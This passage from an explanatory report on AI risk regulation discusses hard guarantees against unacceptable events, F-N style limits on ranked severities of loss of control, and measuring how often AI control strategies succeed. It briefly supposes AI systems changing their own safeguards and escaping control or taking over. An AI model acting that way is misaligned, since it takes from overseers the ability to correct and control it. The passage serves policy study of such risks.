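Jackson and colleagues report a more practical version from Touzet and colleagues, who would require guarantees against categorically unacceptable events and use probabilities for everything else. This resembles the treaties that ban chemical weapons and landmines outright. Governments can obey those treaties by not making the weapons, but developers could lose control of AI without intending to, so a guarantee would have to cover something they can control. For instance, they could promise that no AI system can change its own safeguards, much as aircraft makers must show that no single failure causes a catastrophe.

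Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, considered F-N diagrams for AI developers but set them aside because such diagrams neglect low-probability risks. No published proposal appears to draw a criterion line for AI with numbers on it. *R-BED* comes closest. Where harms can be ranked but not measured, it advises against turning the ranks into numbers and averaging them. Instead, the developer estimates the chance of reaching a given level or worse, by multiplying three probabilities:

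1. the chance that the system fails
2. the chance that a failure leads to harm
3. the chance that the harm reaches the given level

An F-N curve plots how often accidents kill at least a given number of people. A regulator could set limits the same way, replacing death counts with ranked levels of severity, such as Apollo Research's three degrees of loss of control. It might allow a one in 1,000 yearly chance of at least a bounded loss of control, which people can still contain, and a one in 10 million yearly chance of a strict, permanent one. A takeover that killed nobody would count in full, and a developer could not offset a higher chance of one by preventing epidemics. The regulator would still have to decide how far apart to set the limits, and the curve would no longer give expected deaths.

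Any of these rules needs evidence about how likely people are to lose control of AI, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that experts disagree about that likelihood. It recommends trying to measure how often each of the most promising strategies for controlling AI succeeds. Engels and colleagues' estimates of the Compton constant are an early attempt. Such measurements would be most useful if a regulator set the limit first, because a developer who already knew its failure rate could propose a limit just above it.
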